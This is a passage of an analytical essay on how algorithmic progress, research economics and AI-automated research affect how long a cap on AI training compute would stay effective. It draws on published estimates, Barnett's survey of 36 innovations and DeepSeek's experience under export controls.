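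The formula also assumes that g stays constant, which is doubtful once a cap is in force. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* gives the clearest reason. It measures the efficiency of a series of Transformers trained with ever more compute. Their efficiency grows by 63% a year relative to the LSTM, the type of network that Transformers replaced, but not at all relative to a plain Transformer. No new invention separates one model in the series from the next. The 63% appears because the Transformer's advantage over the LSTM widens as training runs get bigger, and under a fixed cap they wouldn't get bigger.

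So some of the progress that researchers measured came from growth in compute. A cap would remove that part, but not the gains that already work at the permitted scale. A cap of 10^24 FLOP is nearly 80 times the size of the training run that the paper uses to represent 2023, so developers working at the limit would keep most of what the field had learned by then. However, the paper bases this argument on experiments with networks of fewer than 30 million weights, and it extrapolates a long way from them.

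Better data may also account for much of the measured progress, as Epoch AI argues, and it isn't clear that gains from data depend on scale in the same way. A shortage of chips for experiments could lower g, and AI systems able to do research could raise it. The years in the table assume that past rates continue, which they may not.

### Who benefits from the gains

Even if everyone learns of a better algorithm on the same day, its effect depends on how much they can spend. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2023) describes two effects. The access effect is that a given level of performance costs less, so more people can reach it. The performance effect is that a given budget buys better performance, so the biggest spenders move ahead again. The paper counts both cheaper chips and better algorithms as efficiency gains. Together these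 cut the cost of training an image classifier to 93% accuracy from over $1,000 in 2017 to $5 in 2021.

Pilz and colleagues illustrate the effects of rising efficiency with a large company, a mid-sized one and an individual. The large company is the first to train a model with some new capability. Later the mid-sized company can afford to do the same, and eventually so can the individual, but by then the large company is far ahead. If the capability is dangerous, it appears first among a few developers whom a government can watch. Those developers can also use their stronger models to prepare defences before others gain the capability, although Pilz and colleagues warn that in some fields, such as biotechnology, a better model may not be enough to defend against a weaker one.

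A cap that binds everyone removes most of the performance effect. Suppose one developer can afford 10^26 FLOP and another 10^24. If efficiency triples without a cap, both triple their effective compute and the richer one stays 100 times ahead. Under a cap of 10^24 FLOP, both train at the limit and the richer one loses that lead. Better algorithms still improve both developers' models, but cheaper chips no longer let the richer one train with more compute. Cheaper chips still help poorer developers reach the limit, which takes only about $2 million of H100s (at 2025 prices) running for a year.

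When better algorithms bring the dangerous model under the cap, every developer that can afford a training run at the cap can train it at about the same time. The capability arrives later than it would have without a cap, but the period in which only a few companies have it may disappear. Pilz and colleagues consider that period important because they want governments to use it for testing and for building defences. They describe a similar loss of lead in fields where performance can hardly improve further, such as reading handwritten digits. Classifiers passed 99% accuracy on that task in the early 2000s, and smaller developers could catch up.

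Some differences between developers would remain. When nobody can win by using more compute, unpublished algorithms become the main advantage, so a cap gives companies a new reason to keep their methods secret even though the law lets them publish. Models trained before the cap would also start ahead. A model trained with 10^27 FLOP used a thousand times as much compute as a new one limited to 10^24. Better algorithms would close that gap in 6.3 years if efficiency improved threefold each year, or in 1.7 years if it improved sixtyfold. Governments could keep using the older models for defence during that time, provided that attackers couldn't get them too.

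### Lowering the ceiling as algorithms improve

The obvious fix is to lower the ceiling on training compute as algorithms improve, as Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of MIRI, proposed in 2023. Barnett likewise says that governments must lower the threshold if developers become able to train catastrophically dangerous models below it. If efficiency grows by a factor of g each year, a ceiling that starts at K and falls to K / g^t after t years keeps the permitted effective compute constant. In the worked example, the dangerous model would then always need 500 times as much compute as the law allows.

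Lowering the ceiling too slowly still helps. If it falls by a factor of h each year, where h is less than g, the time until it fails becomes

t = ln(D/K) / ln(g/h)

If algorithms improve sixfold a year and the ceiling is cut to a third of its level each year, the cap in the example lasts 9 years instead of 3.5. If algorithms improve sixtyfold a year, the same schedule extends the cap's life only from 1.5 years to 2.1. The ceiling can also fall too fast. If it drops to a sixtieth of its level in a year while algorithms improve threefold, developers lose 95% of their permitted effective compute and can't lawfully retrain the models they were working on.

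Somebody therefore has to measure g much better than anyone has so far. Each estimate for language models depends on the models' training compute, capabilities and release dates. Companies often keep the compute figure secret, but a regulator could demand it. The regulator could also train a standard model at the cap every few months, using the best published methods, and record how much it improves. These tests would measure progress at the scale where the cap applies, which none of the historical estimates does, but they would miss any methods companies hadn't published.

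Companies would have good reason not to publish their algorithmic improvements. Under a falling ceiling, each improvement a company reveals reduces the compute that it and everyone else may use next year, while keeping the improvement secret gives the company both a better model and a higher ceiling. Any official estimate of g would also attract lobbying, and since changing the benchmark or target can change the result several-fold, each side would find a credible estimate to support its position.

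The correction also comes late, and a one-year lag leaves the ceiling too high by a factor of g for that whole year. With a review every two years, permitted effective compute grows 9-fold between reviews if progress is threefold a year, and 36-fold if it is sixfold. At sixtyfold it would grow 3,600-fold, and the cap in the example would fail before the first review. A sudden change is hard to spot in time. In Ho and colleagues' tests on simulated data, their benchmark method could detect a doubling in the pace of progress within two or three months, but it also raised false alarms in 38% of runs where nothing had changed. After detecting a change, governments would still have to agree on a new cap.

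A single large invention would outpace any schedule that lowers the cap smoothly. Ho and colleagues (2024) estimate that the Transformer alone was equivalent to a 7.2-fold increase in compute, or almost two years of ordinary algorithmic progress. A government could prepare for such a jump by setting the cap well below the level it thinks is dangerous, though this would ban more harmless work from the start. Lowering the cap afterwards wouldn't repair the damage, because models trained under the old cap would still exist. Barnett considers continued algorithmic progress almost impossible to reverse.

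Even a perfectly measured ceiling eventually restricts ordinary computing. One H100 performs about 1.6 × 10^22 FLOP in a year at 50% utilisation. A ceiling that starts at 10^24 FLOP and falls in step with algorithmic progress drops below that after 3.8 years if algorithms improve threefold a year, 2.3 years at sixfold and one year at sixtyfold. From then on, the law restricts what a person may do with a single chip. At threefold progress, the same happens about two years later to a gaming card with a tenth of the H100's speed (a round figure for illustration).

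Much of the work that a low ceiling forbids has nothing to do with general-purpose AI. Pilz and colleagues put the training compute of AlphaFold, a system that predicts the shapes of proteins, at about 10^20 FLOP. If algorithms improved threefold a year, the ceiling would fall to that level in 8.4 years. A new AlphaFold would still fit under it if methods in biology improved as fast as those for language models. But a review of over 100 families of algorithms, cited in the 2024 paper, found that some had improved enormously and many hardly at all. Researchers in the slower fields would be allowed less compute every year because of advances in language models that didn't help them. Lawmakers could exempt narrow systems, but would then need a way to tell them from general ones.

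When the ceiling reaches one gaming card, the dangerous model in the example still needs hundreds of them, so inspectors still have something to look for. Even so, Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, already count algorithmic progress among the core difficulties of checking compliance. In Barnett's extreme case, one card is enough to train the dangerous model, and governing AI through compute probably stops being feasible. If the card runs for a year, that happens after 11.5 years at threefold annual progress, 7.1 at sixfold and 3.1 at sixtyfold.

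Those dates assume that efficiency can improve another 300,000-fold, and nobody has shown that it can. The 2024 paper's extrapolation implies a 22,000-fold gain between 2014 and 2023, but its data show no gain even half that large. The paper says it offers no compelling evidence that very small training runs will ever match very large ones.

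## How much algorithmic research depends on compute

The growth rates in the previous section come from a period when researchers had more chips every year. A cap would end that, and it could slow algorithmic research even without restricting it directly, because researchers can rarely tell whether a new training method works without testing it. They train one model with the method and one without it, then compare the errors. They try several settings for each, since a bad setting can make a good method look bad. If the result holds up, they repeat the comparison at a few larger sizes and extrapolate to the size they care about.

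A limit on each training run also restricts how large these comparisons can be, and results from small models can mislead. The 2020 Kaplan rule, a forerunner of the Chinchilla rule, recommended too little training text as compute budgets grew. According to *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, later researchers traced this mistake partly to the small size of the models used to derive the rule.

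### What 36 innovations cost to develop

In July 2025, Peter Barnett of MIRI estimated how much compute researchers use to develop new algorithms in *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*. He started with two open models, Meta's Llama 3 and the Chinese company DeepSeek's V3, because they were the best of their kind on release and their developers had described the training in detail. He listed 36 pre-training innovations the developers had used, drawing on those descriptions and those of three earlier models in the same families. The innovations include the Transformer, a method for cutting text into pieces, and several ways of splitting one model across thousands of chips.

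For each innovation, he estimated the total FLOP used to train all the models in the original paper and recorded the combined speed of the hardware. "Attention Is All You Need", which introduced the Transformer, used about 4 × 10^19 FLOP on one machine with eight chips, whose combined speed was less than a tenth of an H100's. A single H100 at 50% utilisation could repeat all the paper's experiments in about a day.

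Nine of the 36 methods took almost no FLOP to develop. Most of these perform the same mathematics in an order that suits the chips better, so their inventors could show that the result was right without training a whole model. They still needed a lot of hardware for a short time. ZeRO, a method for sharing a model's memory load among chips, used hardware equivalent to about 50 H100s.

Barnett found that a cap equal to the training compute of GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 language model, would have ruled out about half of the innovations, as would a limit of eight H100s. He concluded that compute caps alone are unlikely to slow algorithmic progress dramatically. The table applies other limits to the figures in his list, assuming 10^15 FLOP/s per H100. The hardware rows cover only the 23 innovations whose hardware he could establish.

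| Limit on the work behind one innovation | Innovations that fit |
|---|---|
| 10^21 FLOP in total | 18 of 36 |
| 10^22 FLOP in total | 24 of 36 |
| 10^23 FLOP in total | 29 of 36 |
| 10^24 FLOP in total | 36 of 36 |
| 16 H100s | 16 of 23 |
| 100 H100s | 20 of 23 |
| 500 H100s | 23 of 23 |

The innovation on the list that used the most compute was a version of multi-token prediction (training a model to predict several words ahead). All its experiments together used less than half of the 10^24 FLOP that MIRI's proposed treaty would allow for a single run. The treaty's ban would therefore have stopped none of this published work, and two thirds of the innovations wouldn't have needed approval for a run. The treaty's limit of 16 H100s outside monitored facilities would have affected seven of the innovations. All seven help developers train large models on many chips, so they matter least to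 someone who is allowed only a few.

These figures leave out a lot of compute. Barnett calls his totals a lower bound on what researchers used, because papers report the experiments that worked and omit the failures. Researchers may have needed less than these totals, though, since a team with plenty of chips has little reason to limit its use. He also counted only the compute in the paper that introduced each innovation. Showing that a method still works in a much bigger model often takes more compute than inventing it, and other teams may do that work years later.

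The list also excludes all post-training methods and any unpublished methods from OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. It gives every innovation the same weight, so losing the Transformer counts the same as losing a better way to split text into tokens. A cap that ruled out half the list might therefore remove much more or much less than half the progress.

Among algorithmic innovations that used a significant amount of compute, the FLOP used to develop each new one grew about 2.5-fold a year, and the speed of the hardware used grew about 2.1-fold. If both trends continued to 2028, the median innovation would take 10^24 FLOP and about 1,000 H100s, and Barnett thinks caps at those levels might slow research. But some of this growth may have happened only because researchers use whatever chips they have. He expects that if compute were scarce, they would run smaller experiments and stop unpromising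 ones earlier.

### Methods that help small models and methods that don't

To measure how much an innovation is worth at a given model size, researchers use the compute-equivalent gain:

gain = compute needed with the old method / compute needed with the new one

Both models must reach the same performance. A gain of 2 means the new method halves the compute, and a gain below 1 means it makes training less efficient.

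In *Rethinking LLM Advancement*, Sanderson, Foley and colleagues (2025) measured the gain from several innovations on scaled-down versions of GPT-2. Josephson (2025) describes the same project in *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?*, a guest post for Epoch AI's newsletter Gradient Updates. The team trained a model with about 50 million weights and another with about 110 million, each for 50,000 steps. They then added one innovation at a time and counted the steps the modified model took to match the plain model's final error. An innovation that matched it in 25,000 steps would score 2. If the modified model never matched it, they used that model's own lowest error as the target and counted the steps the plain model had taken to reach it.

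Multi-query attention is their example of a scale-dependent innovation. Attention is the mechanism that lets a Transformer use earlier words when processing the current one. It has several parallel parts, called heads, and each head normally stores two sets of numbers, called keys and values, for every earlier word. These take up a lot of memory when a big model processes a long text. Multi-query attention makes all the heads share one set of keys and values, so a model with 16 heads stores a sixteenth as much. When Google's Noam Shazeer introduced it in 2019, it cut the time a decoder took to produce each piece of text from 46 microseconds to 3.8. Small models rarely run short of memory, so sharing keys and values mostly makes them a little worse.

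Layer normalisation is a scale-independent algorithmic improvement. It rescales the numbers passing through a network to keep them in a steady range, using only the average and spread within a single input. In the 2016 paper that introduced it, an LSTM with layer normalisation needed about 60% of the usual training steps. The network was tiny by today's standards, but large models still use layer normalisation or a close variant.

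| Innovation | Gain at 50 million weights | Gain at 110 million weights |
|---|---|---|
| Multi-query attention | 0.67 | 0.93 |
| Sparse attention (looks at only some earlier words) | 0.52 | 0.96 |
| Layer normalisation | 1.84 | 1.42 |
| Rotary embedding (encodes word positions) | 1.87 | 1.35 |
| FlashAttention (uses chip memory better) | 1.06 | 1.00 |
| The last three together | 3.48 | 1.80 |

The gains in the first two rows move in the direction Sanderson and colleagues expected, but neither reaches 1, so the experiment doesn't show that either method helps. The reported numbers are also inconsistent. In the larger model, sparse attention finished with a lower error than the plain model (3.418 against 3.542), and so did multi-query attention, by a much smaller margin. By the paper's definition, both should therefore have a gain of at least 1. If the reported errors are right, both methods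 had already begun to help at 110 million weights.

The last row weakens the claim that some gains hold at every scale. Josephson cites the combined 3.5-fold gain as evidence that progress can continue on fixed hardware, but the gain fell by nearly half when the model roughly doubled in size. Two sizes are too few to predict the gain in a model a thousand times bigger. FlashAttention's main benefit doesn't appear in the table because it saves time without saving FLOP. It cut the larger model's training time from 484 minutes to 320.

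The case that scale-dependent innovations matter most therefore depends on the team's review of earlier work. There they estimate a 20- to 50-fold gain for the Transformer and a 7- to 11-fold gain for the mixture of experts, against about 1.7-fold each for layer normalisation and rotary embedding. Josephson guesses that scale-dependent methods account for perhaps 99% of the cumulative gain. But an innovation can depend heavily on scale and still be clearly useful far below a cap. The lower estimate for the Transformer comes from a translation model that took 3.3 × 10^18 FLOP to train, about a 300,000th of the limit in MIRI's treaty.

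### How much of the gain needs large runs

*On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* gives the clearest account of how a gain can grow with compute. Hans Gundlach and colleagues at MIT trained Transformers and LSTMs of different sizes and plotted the error against training compute. After they subtracted 1.9, their estimate of the error that no model can remove, the rest fell as

Transformer: error ∝ C^(−0.093)

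LSTM: error ∝ C^(−0.067)

The Transformer's error falls faster than the LSTM's as compute grows, so its advantage keeps widening. To match an LSTM trained with compute C, a Transformer needs compute proportional to C^(0.067/0.093), or about C^0.72. The compute-equivalent gain is the LSTM's compute divided by the Transformer's, which grows as C^0.28. Each tenfold increase in the LSTM's compute therefore nearly doubles the gain (10^0.28 ≈ 1.9). In the experiments, the gain was 7.9 at an easy target and 29 at a harder one, and the researchers extrapolate it to about 77 at 2017 compute levels.

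Most later refinements didn't behave like this. When the team undid four improvements made to the Transformer since 2017, including changes to its normalisation and its way of encoding positions, the exponent barely changed, from 0.093 to 0.089. Small improvements also overlap. Multiplying the gains measured separately predicts a 21.7-fold improvement over the LSTM, but the combination delivered 7.9-fold. The researchers estimate that progress from 2012 to 2023 may have brought only about a 20-fold gain at 10^16 FLOP, compared with a total of 3,360-fold at the compute levels of 2023.

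That larger total is sensitive to the difference between the two exponents. If the difference is 25% smaller or larger than measured, while the curves still fit the results at 10^16 FLOP, the total ranges from 485 to 35,860. The team also found little earlier work on scaling LSTMs, and better settings might narrow the gap between LSTMs and the Transformer. But the Transformer and the Chinchilla rule account for most of the gain in every version of the calculation.

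In a separate experiment, Patel and Han (2026) also found slow progress in small runs. For *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, they trained models on combinations of public training recipes and text collections from 2019 to 2025, with up to 10^19 FLOP. Better data gave a 12-fold gain over the period, and better recipes gave a 3.7-fold gain. Together they improved efficiency by 1.57-fold a year, about half the usually quoted threefold rate. The two gains were largely independent, so a new recipe rarely needed a particular text collection to work.

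Patel and Han suspect that many recipe improvements help only in bigger models, mainly by stopping training from breaking down. Careful data selection may matter less in those models, because a large network can absorb plenty of mediocre text. If so, a cap would favour work on data, which researchers can test with little compute. But the models tested were tiny, the test questions were fairly easy, and the experiment left out synthetic data and reinforcement learning.

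No comparable measurement exists for reinforcement learning. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* (2026) suggests that it depends on scale too, since a model has to succeed at a task occasionally before training can reward the success, and a model that is too small may never succeed.

Forethought, a research organisation, concludes that if most algorithmic gains need growing compute, a fixed cap on training runs stays effective for longer than the usual estimates imply, and the case for banning research is weaker. Using an earlier version of the MIT paper, it calculates that efficiency would have doubled about every 13 months with compute fixed at 10^18 FLOP, compared with about every 7 months with compute growing as it did. Almost all of the progress at fixed compute still comes from the Transformer.

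The direction is right, but 10^18 FLOP is a millionth of the MIRI limit and a billionth of Aguirre's. A cap at either level would leave most past gains in place. It would also block any new method that is useful only above the cap, and nobody knows how many such methods there are.

### Whether a cap hides good ideas

Forethought also argues that large experiments make good ideas easier to recognise. A method with a hundredfold advantage outperforms the alternatives even when implemented badly, but careless tuning can hide a 1.2-fold advantage. On this view, a compute cap reduces the number of discoveries as well as their value.

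Tom Davidson, a researcher who studies automated AI research, has objected that people can extrapolate from small experiments, and that algorithmic progress hasn't slowed even though there are few frontier-scale runs. Josephson answers that the experiments now called small are larger than they used to be. Leading laboratories test ideas on dozens or hundreds of H100s, which is enough to identify methods that depend on scale. Most independent researchers can't get nearly that many.

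Josephson's reply does little to support a cap on training runs. A hundred H100s running for a week at 50% utilisation perform about 3 × 10^22 FLOP, so the experiments he describes would stay legal under the MIRI limit, although a run that large would need approval. A tight limit on hardware would affect these experiments much more.

The MIT experiments themselves support Davidson's view. The final runs took three days on eight V100s, which are older and slower than the H100, yet they showed that the Transformer scales better than the LSTM. Researchers who compare slopes across several sizes can find a scale-dependent method without a large run. They can also get the slope wrong, as the Kaplan rule shows, and a cap would make such mistakes harder to catch. But by Barnett's estimate, the work behind the Chinchilla rule, which corrected Kaplan's, took about 10^23 FLOP, so even that correction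 would have been possible under MIRI's cap on runs.

Scale can therefore matter even though past discoveries took little compute. A cap of 10^24 FLOP per run would have allowed all 36 of Barnett's innovations, and it would affect research mainly by preventing the gains that innovations bring in larger models. To make discovery difficult, governments would also have to severely limit compute for experiments.

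### Chinese AI under export controls

Export controls offer a partial test. Since 2022 the United States has restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China, while Chinese researchers have remained free to read, invent and publish algorithms. DeepSeek, the best-known case, used 2.79 million chip-hours on H800s for the final training run of its V3 model, released in December 2024. Meta's Llama 3.1 405B took 30.8 million hours on H100s, a more powerful chip, and Sanderson and colleagues judge Llama's performance comparable to V3's or worse.

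DeepSeek achieved this result partly through its own efficiency work. It developed a more compact way to store attention's keys and values, divided its mixture of experts more finely than others had, and did much of the arithmetic with low-precision numbers. Many people took the result as proof that scarcity had forced a Chinese company to be clever and that the controls had backfired.

Dario Amodei disputed this in *On DeepSeek and Export Controls* (January 2025). He accepts that the engineering was impressive but puts the cost within the normal trend. He estimates fourfold progress a year and assumes that V3 was about twofold behind the leading American models of a year earlier on the same scale. Such a model should cost about an eighth as much (4 × 2), and he thinks V3's saving was no better than that. He describes V3 as close to American models that were 7 to 10 months older. Amodei runs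 a competitor and wrote the essay to defend tighter controls, so he had reasons to play the achievement down. He also didn't disclose the exact cost of Anthropic's own model, which readers would need to check the comparison.

His better argument is that DeepSeek wasn't very short of chips. According to press reports, it had 50,000 chips of the H100's generation, worth about $1 billion, and he guessed that the big American companies had only two or three times as many. Some were H800s, which DeepSeek could buy legally until October 2023, and some were H20s, which were weaker and still on sale at the time. Any H100s must have been smuggled, he says, because the controls had covered that chip since its release. Nvidia maintained that DeepSeek's work fully complied with the rules. If the reports were right, DeepSeek had enough hardware for many experiments, so its success is weak evidence about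 research under a tight cap.

DeepSeek's chief executive had a different view. In a remark that Sanderson and colleagues quote, he said money had never been the company's problem and that "bans on shipments of advanced chips are the problem". Both men may be right, since a company can have plenty of chips for research but too few for the largest training runs. Either way, the chief executive's remark suggests that he expected DeepSeek to do better with more hardware.

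Barnett's list also counts against the idea that a scarcity of compute produces inventions that need little of it. Of the 17 innovations he traced in DeepSeek-V3, only five came from DeepSeek, and he warns that developers tend to cite their own work too readily. The other 12 came from researchers elsewhere, many of them at companies with plenty of chips. Four of DeepSeek's five are among the 12 most compute-intensive of the 36, at between 9 × 10^22 and 1.7 × 10^23 FLOP each. They are recent, and recent innovations generally took more compute, but these figures still show that DeepSeek did not rely on tiny experiments.

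Distillation could also explain part of the result. DeepSeek reportedly trained on the outputs of Western models, though Amodei declined to take a position on those reports. Chinese companies could also rent advanced chips in other countries, a practice that the American rule of November 2026 is meant to restrict. Both distillation and renting chips abroad make a company look more efficient than its own research has made it.

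A worldwide cap would remove some of the help that DeepSeek got from other developers' work. Nobody would train new models above the limit for others to distil, and researchers everywhere would test ideas under the same restriction. DeepSeek's record is therefore better evidence of how fast a well-equipped follower can catch up than of how fast the whole field would advance with scarce compute.

Scarcity could still backfire. While compute budgets keep growing, a company can do well by looking for methods that can use twice as much compute as last time. If its budget were fixed for years, it might instead put its best researchers on methods that need far less compute, and one of those could also work at large scale. Barnett considers a shift towards low-compute innovations plausible. But companies already have a strong incentive to find such methods because, as Amodei points out, they spend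 whatever they save on training smarter models. DeepSeek's results don't show whether scarcity helps, since nobody knows what its researchers would have found with unlimited chips.

The 7-to-10-month gap is also an early figure, based on models trained in 2024, before the newest generation of clusters. Amodei expected the controls to widen the difference in hardware greatly after that. A long compute shortage would be harder to offset with unrestricted algorithmic research than the shortage DeepSeek had coped with by January 2025.

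## How much time a cap buys while research continues

If algorithms keep improving threefold a year, a cap set 500 times below the compute that a dangerous model needs will last 5.7 years. But algorithms improved at that rate while chips were also growing, and a cap on hardware would stop that growth. How much progress would then slow depends mostly on how fast good ideas run out, and on whether more researchers (human or AI) can make up for the experiments that the cap prevents.

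### Research with a fixed input

Economists often describe research with an equation that Charles Jones proposed in 1995 for the whole economy. Applied to algorithms, it is

growth rate of A = k × R^λ × A^(−β)

R is research input, which combines researchers and experiment compute. λ measures how much extra input helps. At λ = 1, doubling R doubles the rate of progress, and at lower values some of the extra effort duplicates work already under way. β measures how fast ideas get harder to find. At β = 1, each doubling of efficiency halves the rate of progress from the same input. The constant k sets the scale.

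Suppose a cap freezes R completely. Efficiency starts at A = 1 and at first grows at a rate g0. The solution is then

A(t) = (1 + β × g0 × t)^(1/β)

If g0 = ln 3 (about 1.1, which corresponds to today's threefold yearly gain), β = 1 and input is frozen, A is about 12 after ten years. If threefold yearly progress had continued, it would be 3^10, or 59,049. Progress falls to about 10% in the tenth year, and the 500-fold gain that defeats the cap takes 454 years. These numbers are an illustration, not a forecast, but they show how much of the usual growth rate could come from adding people and chips.

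Some evidence suggests that β is near 1. Ho and Whitfill (2025), in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, fitted the equation to computer vision, reinforcement learning and language models, using the number of published papers as a stand-in for research input. Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, calculated that the average of the central estimates is λ = 1.40 and β = 1.01. Paper counts are a crude measure because they miss ideas borrowed from neighbouring fields, and the fit also assumes that progress ran at a constant rate.

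A history of steady growth is also not enough to determine β. When research input R grows steadily, the growth rate of A settles at λ/β times that of R, so the history determines only the ratio λ/β, called the returns to research. If research input and efficiency have both tripled every year, for example, λ = β = 1 and λ = β = 0.5 both fit that history perfectly, but they imply very different gains once the input is frozen. At β = 0.5, efficiency rises 42-fold in ten years, and the 500-fold gain takes 39 years, compared with 454 years at β = 1.

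Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho (2024), in *Estimating Idea Production*, make a related criticism of a well-known study that put the returns at about 0.32 for the whole American economy. They argue that one should trust this estimate, and even the finding that ideas get harder to find, only if one accepts that λ is well above zero, for which the study gives no evidence.

For software, the ratio is probably around 1. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) reports their estimate for computer chess, which has the best data, as 0.83 with a standard error of 0.15. Their median estimates for other kinds of software are above 1, but the differences are not statistically significant. Ho and Whitfill's central estimates run from 1.2 to 1.9, with 90% intervals that together span about 0.4 to 3.2.

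### Whether researchers can replace experiments

A cap on hardware can't freeze R entirely, because companies could still hire more researchers. The elasticity of substitution, σ, measures how well extra researchers can replace compute. If researchers become 1% more expensive relative to compute, a cost-minimising company raises its ratio of compute to researchers by σ percent. Researchers and compute are good substitutes when σ is above 1 and poor substitutes when it is below 1.

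With equal weights on experiment compute X and labour L, the standard formula is

R = (½ X^ρ + ½ L^ρ)^(1/ρ), where ρ = (σ − 1)/σ

The table sets X and L to 1, holds X there and increases L.

| σ | Research input with 100 times the labour | Research input with unlimited labour |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2.0 | 2 |
| 0.83 | 6.0 | 32 |
| 1 | 10 | no limit |
| 2 | 30 | no limit |

If σ is below 1, a hardware freeze therefore limits research input, however many researchers or AI systems are added. That limit can still be high. In *Will compute bottlenecks prevent a software intelligence explosion?*, Davidson uses the second row's value and finds that unlimited superintelligent labour would speed up software progress about 30-fold.

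Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, estimated σ from how far OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek shifted towards compute as it became much cheaper relative to researchers' wages between 2014 and 2024. Their estimate was 2.58, which would make compute and researchers strong substitutes.

They then assumed instead that researchers need experiments close to the size of the largest current model. The number of these a company can run is its research compute divided by its training compute. Each such experiment took more compute as models grew. Under this assumption, the estimate of σ was −0.10. A negative value is impossible in the model, but this one is statistically indistinguishable from zero, which would mean that extra researchers achieve nothing without extra experiments.

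So the same data support opposite conclusions, and there are only 27 observations, each covering one company in one year. Whitfill and Wu had no direct figures for research compute, so they assumed that it was a third of training compute at every company in every year, based on a press report about OpenAI in 2024. Epoch AI has since estimated that experiments took 90% of OpenAI's research and development compute that year and final training runs only 10%. A constant error in the ratio wouldn't affect σ, but a ratio that changed over time would. This matters most for the frontier version, because a constant ratio implies that the number of frontier experiments never changed. The first estimate also depends on how Whitfill and Wu calculate the price of compute. They describe their robustness checks as qualitatively similar, but a different calculation lowers that estimate from 2.58 to 0.89,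 which is below 1.

The frontier version also implies that capping only the size of training runs could loosen the bottleneck for research at the permitted scale. If a cap cuts the largest run from 10^27 to 10^24 FLOP, the same research compute is enough for a thousand times as many full-size experiments. A hardware limit wouldn't have this effect unless it cut the largest runs more than it cut research compute. Better algorithms wouldn't loosen the bottleneck either, because a full-size experiment would still use 10^24 FLOP.

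### A forecast with slower compute growth

In *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025) calculate how much AI progress would slow if compute grew more slowly. They measure capability by time horizon, a metric from METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI systems. An AI system's time horizon is how long humans take to do the software tasks that the system completes with a 50% success rate.

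Their model uses the research equation above but makes experiment compute the only input. Once growth is steady, algorithmic progress is proportional to the growth of experiment compute. If training and experiment compute grow together, the time horizon's growth is also proportional to compute growth, so if compute grows half as fast, so does the time horizon. Treating experiment compute as the only input rules out the possibility that AI researchers could speed up progress without more chips.

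To test part of the model, they compared language models of different sizes within Meta's Llama 3.1 family and Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 family. On logarithmic scales, horizons rose roughly linearly with training compute, with a slope of about 0.45, so ten times the compute gives a horizon a little under three times as long. They used this slope to estimate how much of the historical growth in horizons came from compute, and attributed the rest to algorithms. This gives an algorithmic efficiency gain of about 3.5-fold a year, with a 95% confidence interval from roughly 2-fold to 37-fold.

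The forecast uses OpenAI's spending projections, in which growth slows from about 2028. In this forecast, the slowdown delays an AI system that can complete one-month tasks half the time from 2029 to 2033. At 80% reliability, the delay is seven years. Harder milestones are delayed longer because more of the progress towards them has to happen after the slowdown begins.

Adding human researchers to the model changes the result only a little. Whitfill and colleagues estimate that, with researchers included, halving compute growth would cut horizon growth by about 45% instead of 50%. They appear to have given labour the two-thirds weight that Ho and Whitfill gave to compute, but correcting this would move the estimate only slightly closer to 50%.

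A hardware cap would restrict compute more than this forecast assumes, because compute keeps growing throughout the forecast. The proportional rule predicts no progress if compute stops growing, but it describes only steady growth and omits the slow gains that continue when compute is fixed. If A grows 12-fold in ten years while training compute stays fixed, a slope of 0.45 implies that the time horizon roughly triples. At the pace of 2019 to 2025, when the horizon doubled every seven months, it would triple in less than a year.

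Measurements published in 2026 fit the forecast less well. Chan and colleagues report that the horizon has doubled about every three months since 2024, or 16-fold a year. OpenAI's compute and its models' horizons had grown at nearly the same rate in the 2025 data, so the proportional rule would require compute to grow about 16-fold a year too. The world's supply of AI chips has been growing only about 3.3-fold a year, so something other than the total number of chips has probably sped up progress. Ho and Whitfill suggest that reasoning models could have marked an acceleration in algorithms, so this may have been a one-off gain. But if algorithms can accelerate like this without a matching rise in compute, the estimated delay of four years is too long.

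### When AI systems do the research

The 2025 forecast also leaves out AI systems that do research. Davidson gave an example of their effect in a talk at Anthropic in 2023. One AI system takes three months to write three papers, and the results let two copies of it run on the same chips. If doubling the number of copies again takes four papers, the two copies finish in two months and progress accelerates. If it takes eight, they need four months and progress slows.

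In the equation, R now grows with A, even on fixed hardware, because the same hardware can run more copies of a more efficient AI system. If AI systems do all the research and R is proportional to A, the growth rate becomes proportional to A^(λ−β). Progress accelerates when λ is greater than β, that is, when the returns to research are above 1. People call a very large acceleration of this kind an intelligence explosion.

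Chan and colleagues, who include researchers from OpenAI and Anthropic, calculate how fast efficiency could grow. With λ = 1.40 and β = 1.01, each doubling of efficiency takes about 76% as long as the one before. If the first takes 4.5 months, nine doublings take about 17 months and produce a 512-fold gain. That is enough to offset the cap that lasted 5.7 years in the example with threefold annual progress.

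That calculation ignores experiment compute. Chan and colleagues acknowledge that estimates of the returns come from years when compute grew rapidly, and would be lower if compute were fixed. Ho and Whitfill estimate that companies spend about two thirds of their research money on compute. If σ is exactly 1, labour has the remaining third of the weight, so adding labour alone gives a third of the usual returns. All their estimates of σ fall below 1, so progress speeds up at first and then fades. If σ is 0.83 and unlimited AI labour raises the pace 30-fold, the 454-year wait at λ = β = 1 shrinks to about 15 years.

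AI systems might also make better use of scarce experiments. Davidson suggests they could catch bugs before a run starts, stop experiments as soon as the answer is clear and spend weeks analysing the results. Many post-training improvements need few large experiments. But Josephson argues that the improvements that help most at scale need the most compute to find.

Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, ask whether AI systems already help enough for progress to keep accelerating without more people or compute. They multiply three quantities:

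returns to research × research gained per unit of capability × capability gained per unit of efficiency > 1

They set the first quantity to 1 because research input and algorithmic efficiency have both roughly tripled each year. They measure capability on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which is built from 38 benchmarks, and estimate the third quantity at 6.5. The condition then holds if one more index point raises research productivity by at least 15% (1/6.5). One point is the difference between Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8.

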